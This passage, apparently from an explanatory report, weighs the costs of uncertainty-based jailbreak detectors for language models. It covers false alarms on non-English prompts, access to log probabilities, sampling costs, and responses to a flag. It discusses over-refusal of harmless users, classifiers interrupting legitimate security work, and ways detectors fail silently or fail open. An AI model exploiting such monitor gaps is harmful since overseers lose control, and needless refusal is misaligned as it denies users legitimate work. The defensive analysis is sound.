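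Alshaalan and Rodrigues removed Swahili and Finnish questions from the benign prompts in their smaller test because the way tokenisers split these languages had extreme effects. This makes the comparison between detectors cleaner, but it leaves out some of the users most likely to trigger false alarms. Finnish also fared worst under Boreiko and colleagues' word-pair filter.

An average false positive rate can hide differences between languages. Suppose a filter flags 2 per cent of benign English prompts and 20 per cent of benign prompts in other languages, which make up a tenth of the benign traffic. The overall false positive rate is 3.8 per cent, but more than half of the false alarms affect people writing in languages other than English.

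Users whose prompts the detector judges badly may also get a less reliable second check from a guard model. Rubenbauer and colleagues point out that most of Llama Guard's training data is in English, which limits its performance in other languages, and that the versions covering up to eight languages are much larger.

### Who can read the probabilities

Anyone who runs a model, whether their own or an open one, can compute any of these signals. Other developers depend on what the provider returns through its API, the interface that lets outside software use the model. Rubenbauer and colleagues wrote that most commercial APIs provide the log probabilities of tokens, which give surprisal directly, but the APIs for many of the leading models no longer do.

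According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can get log probabilities only if they turn off the model's reasoning by setting its reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

In July 2025, Google added log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives to Gemini on its Vertex AI service (Dong 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Developers later reported on a forum that their requests for log probabilities from Gemini 3 and 3.1 had suddenly begun to fail (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). In another thread on the same forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the user J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log probabilities.

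Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes how software written for OpenAI's API can use Claude models. This compatibility layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. It raises no error, so a detector that treats missing values as zeros could score every prompt as ordinary.

The OpenAI and Google APIs that offer log probabilities return them for the reply, which does not help a detector that reads the prompt, such as CPD Online. An outside developer can instead score the prompt with a separate model, as NVIDIA does.

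Detectors that score the first tokens of a reply are also harder to apply to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the answer the user sees. A developer would have to choose whether to score the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. By the time the answer begins, whether the model refuses may already be settled, and its uncertainty about refusing could have appeared much earlier.

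### What each signal costs

Reusing the model's own pass over the prompt takes the least computation, but it can still add some. Serving software often calculates probabilities only at the last position of a prompt, where the reply starts, so a provider may have to calculate the rest too. For Llama 2 7B, calculating the probabilities takes about 130 million multiplications per token, roughly 2 per cent of the model's total.

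| Signal | Who can compute it | Extra work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy or surprisal from the main model | The provider, or anyone running an open model | A few per cent of one pass at most |
| First ten tokens of the reply (SENTRY) | The same, plus customers whose API returns log probabilities | A short delay and a similarity calculation |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 Large | Anyone | About 0.1 seconds on a graphics processor, 2 seconds on an ordinary one |
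| Llama Guard, for comparison | Anyone | About 0.5 seconds on an H100 |
| Ten sampled replies | Anyone | Ten more replies, plus grouping them by meaning |

The GPT-2 Large times are NVIDIA's averages over ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, with the check running in a separate container. NVIDIA's tutorial *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends these checks as a fast and cheap alternative to asking a language model about every prompt. This recommendation is reasonable on a graphics processor, but on an ordinary processor the check takes about four times as long as Llama Guard on an H100. The hardware and prompts differ too much for an exact comparison.

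Sampling is expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. One 200-token reply to a 500-token prompt costs 1.5 cents, and sampling ten more replies in separate requests costs another 15 cents, not counting reasoning tokens. For a service with a million such prompts a day, the original replies would cost $15,000 a day and the sampling another $150,000. Discounts for reused input would reduce only the prompt's share of the bill.

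The version of semantic entropy that only counts replies needs no probabilities, so it would work with any API. Anthropic's compatibility route returns one reply per request, so a developer would have to send the prompt ten times. Sampling only for prompts that a first check has flagged would be cheaper. If that check flags a tenth of the traffic, the daily cost of sampling falls to $15,000.

### After a flag

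A system can refuse a flagged prompt outright, which is the harshest response to a harmless user. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent per message and independent errors, about 18 per cent of harmless 20-message conversations would include at least one refusal. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a user whose Finnish or pasted code triggers one false positive will often send more of the same. Fewer people would then be affected, but some would be refused repeatedly.

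Paraphrasing a flagged prompt is gentler than refusing it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase prompts, hoping to break the exact token sequence of an adversarial suffix while keeping the meaning of ordinary instructions. This worked well in most settings but sometimes made the model's answers worse, which is a reason to paraphrase only flagged prompts. Harmless users would then usually get normal answers, even when flagged by mistake. Paraphrasing would probably do less against role-play attacks, because they work through the prompt's meaning, which paraphrasing keeps.

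Another option is to remove only the suspected suffix, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues have not tested this with CPD Online. If the estimate of where the suffix starts is wrong, the system could delete part of a real question.

The rarity of attacks also makes human review inefficient. In the example with 1 per cent attacks, the detector flags 10,700 of 100,000 prompts. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 178 hours and find 800 attacks. Reviewing only users with repeated flags could be more efficient, unless those users are flagged because they write in a language the scoring model handles badly.

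According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, classifiers for cyber and biological misuse run while GPT-5.6 writes its reply. They can block a request, or pause the reply for several seconds while they review it. OpenAI warns that they may occasionally interrupt legitimate work, especially in security, where defence and attack can look similar at first. It does not describe the classifiers as using the model's uncertainty.

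The developer also has to decide what happens when the detector stops working. In NeMo Guardrails, a request goes through if the detector times out, returns an error or cannot be reached. The toolkit logs the failure but sends no error to the software that made the request, so NVIDIA advises developers to monitor the detector and use other checks that don't rely on an outside service.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave open how to explain an alarm to the user and what to do when detectors disagree. A guard model can at least identify the suspected kind of harm. An entropy score can show where in the message the sum rose, but it doesn't give a reason that would help someone rephrase a harmless question.
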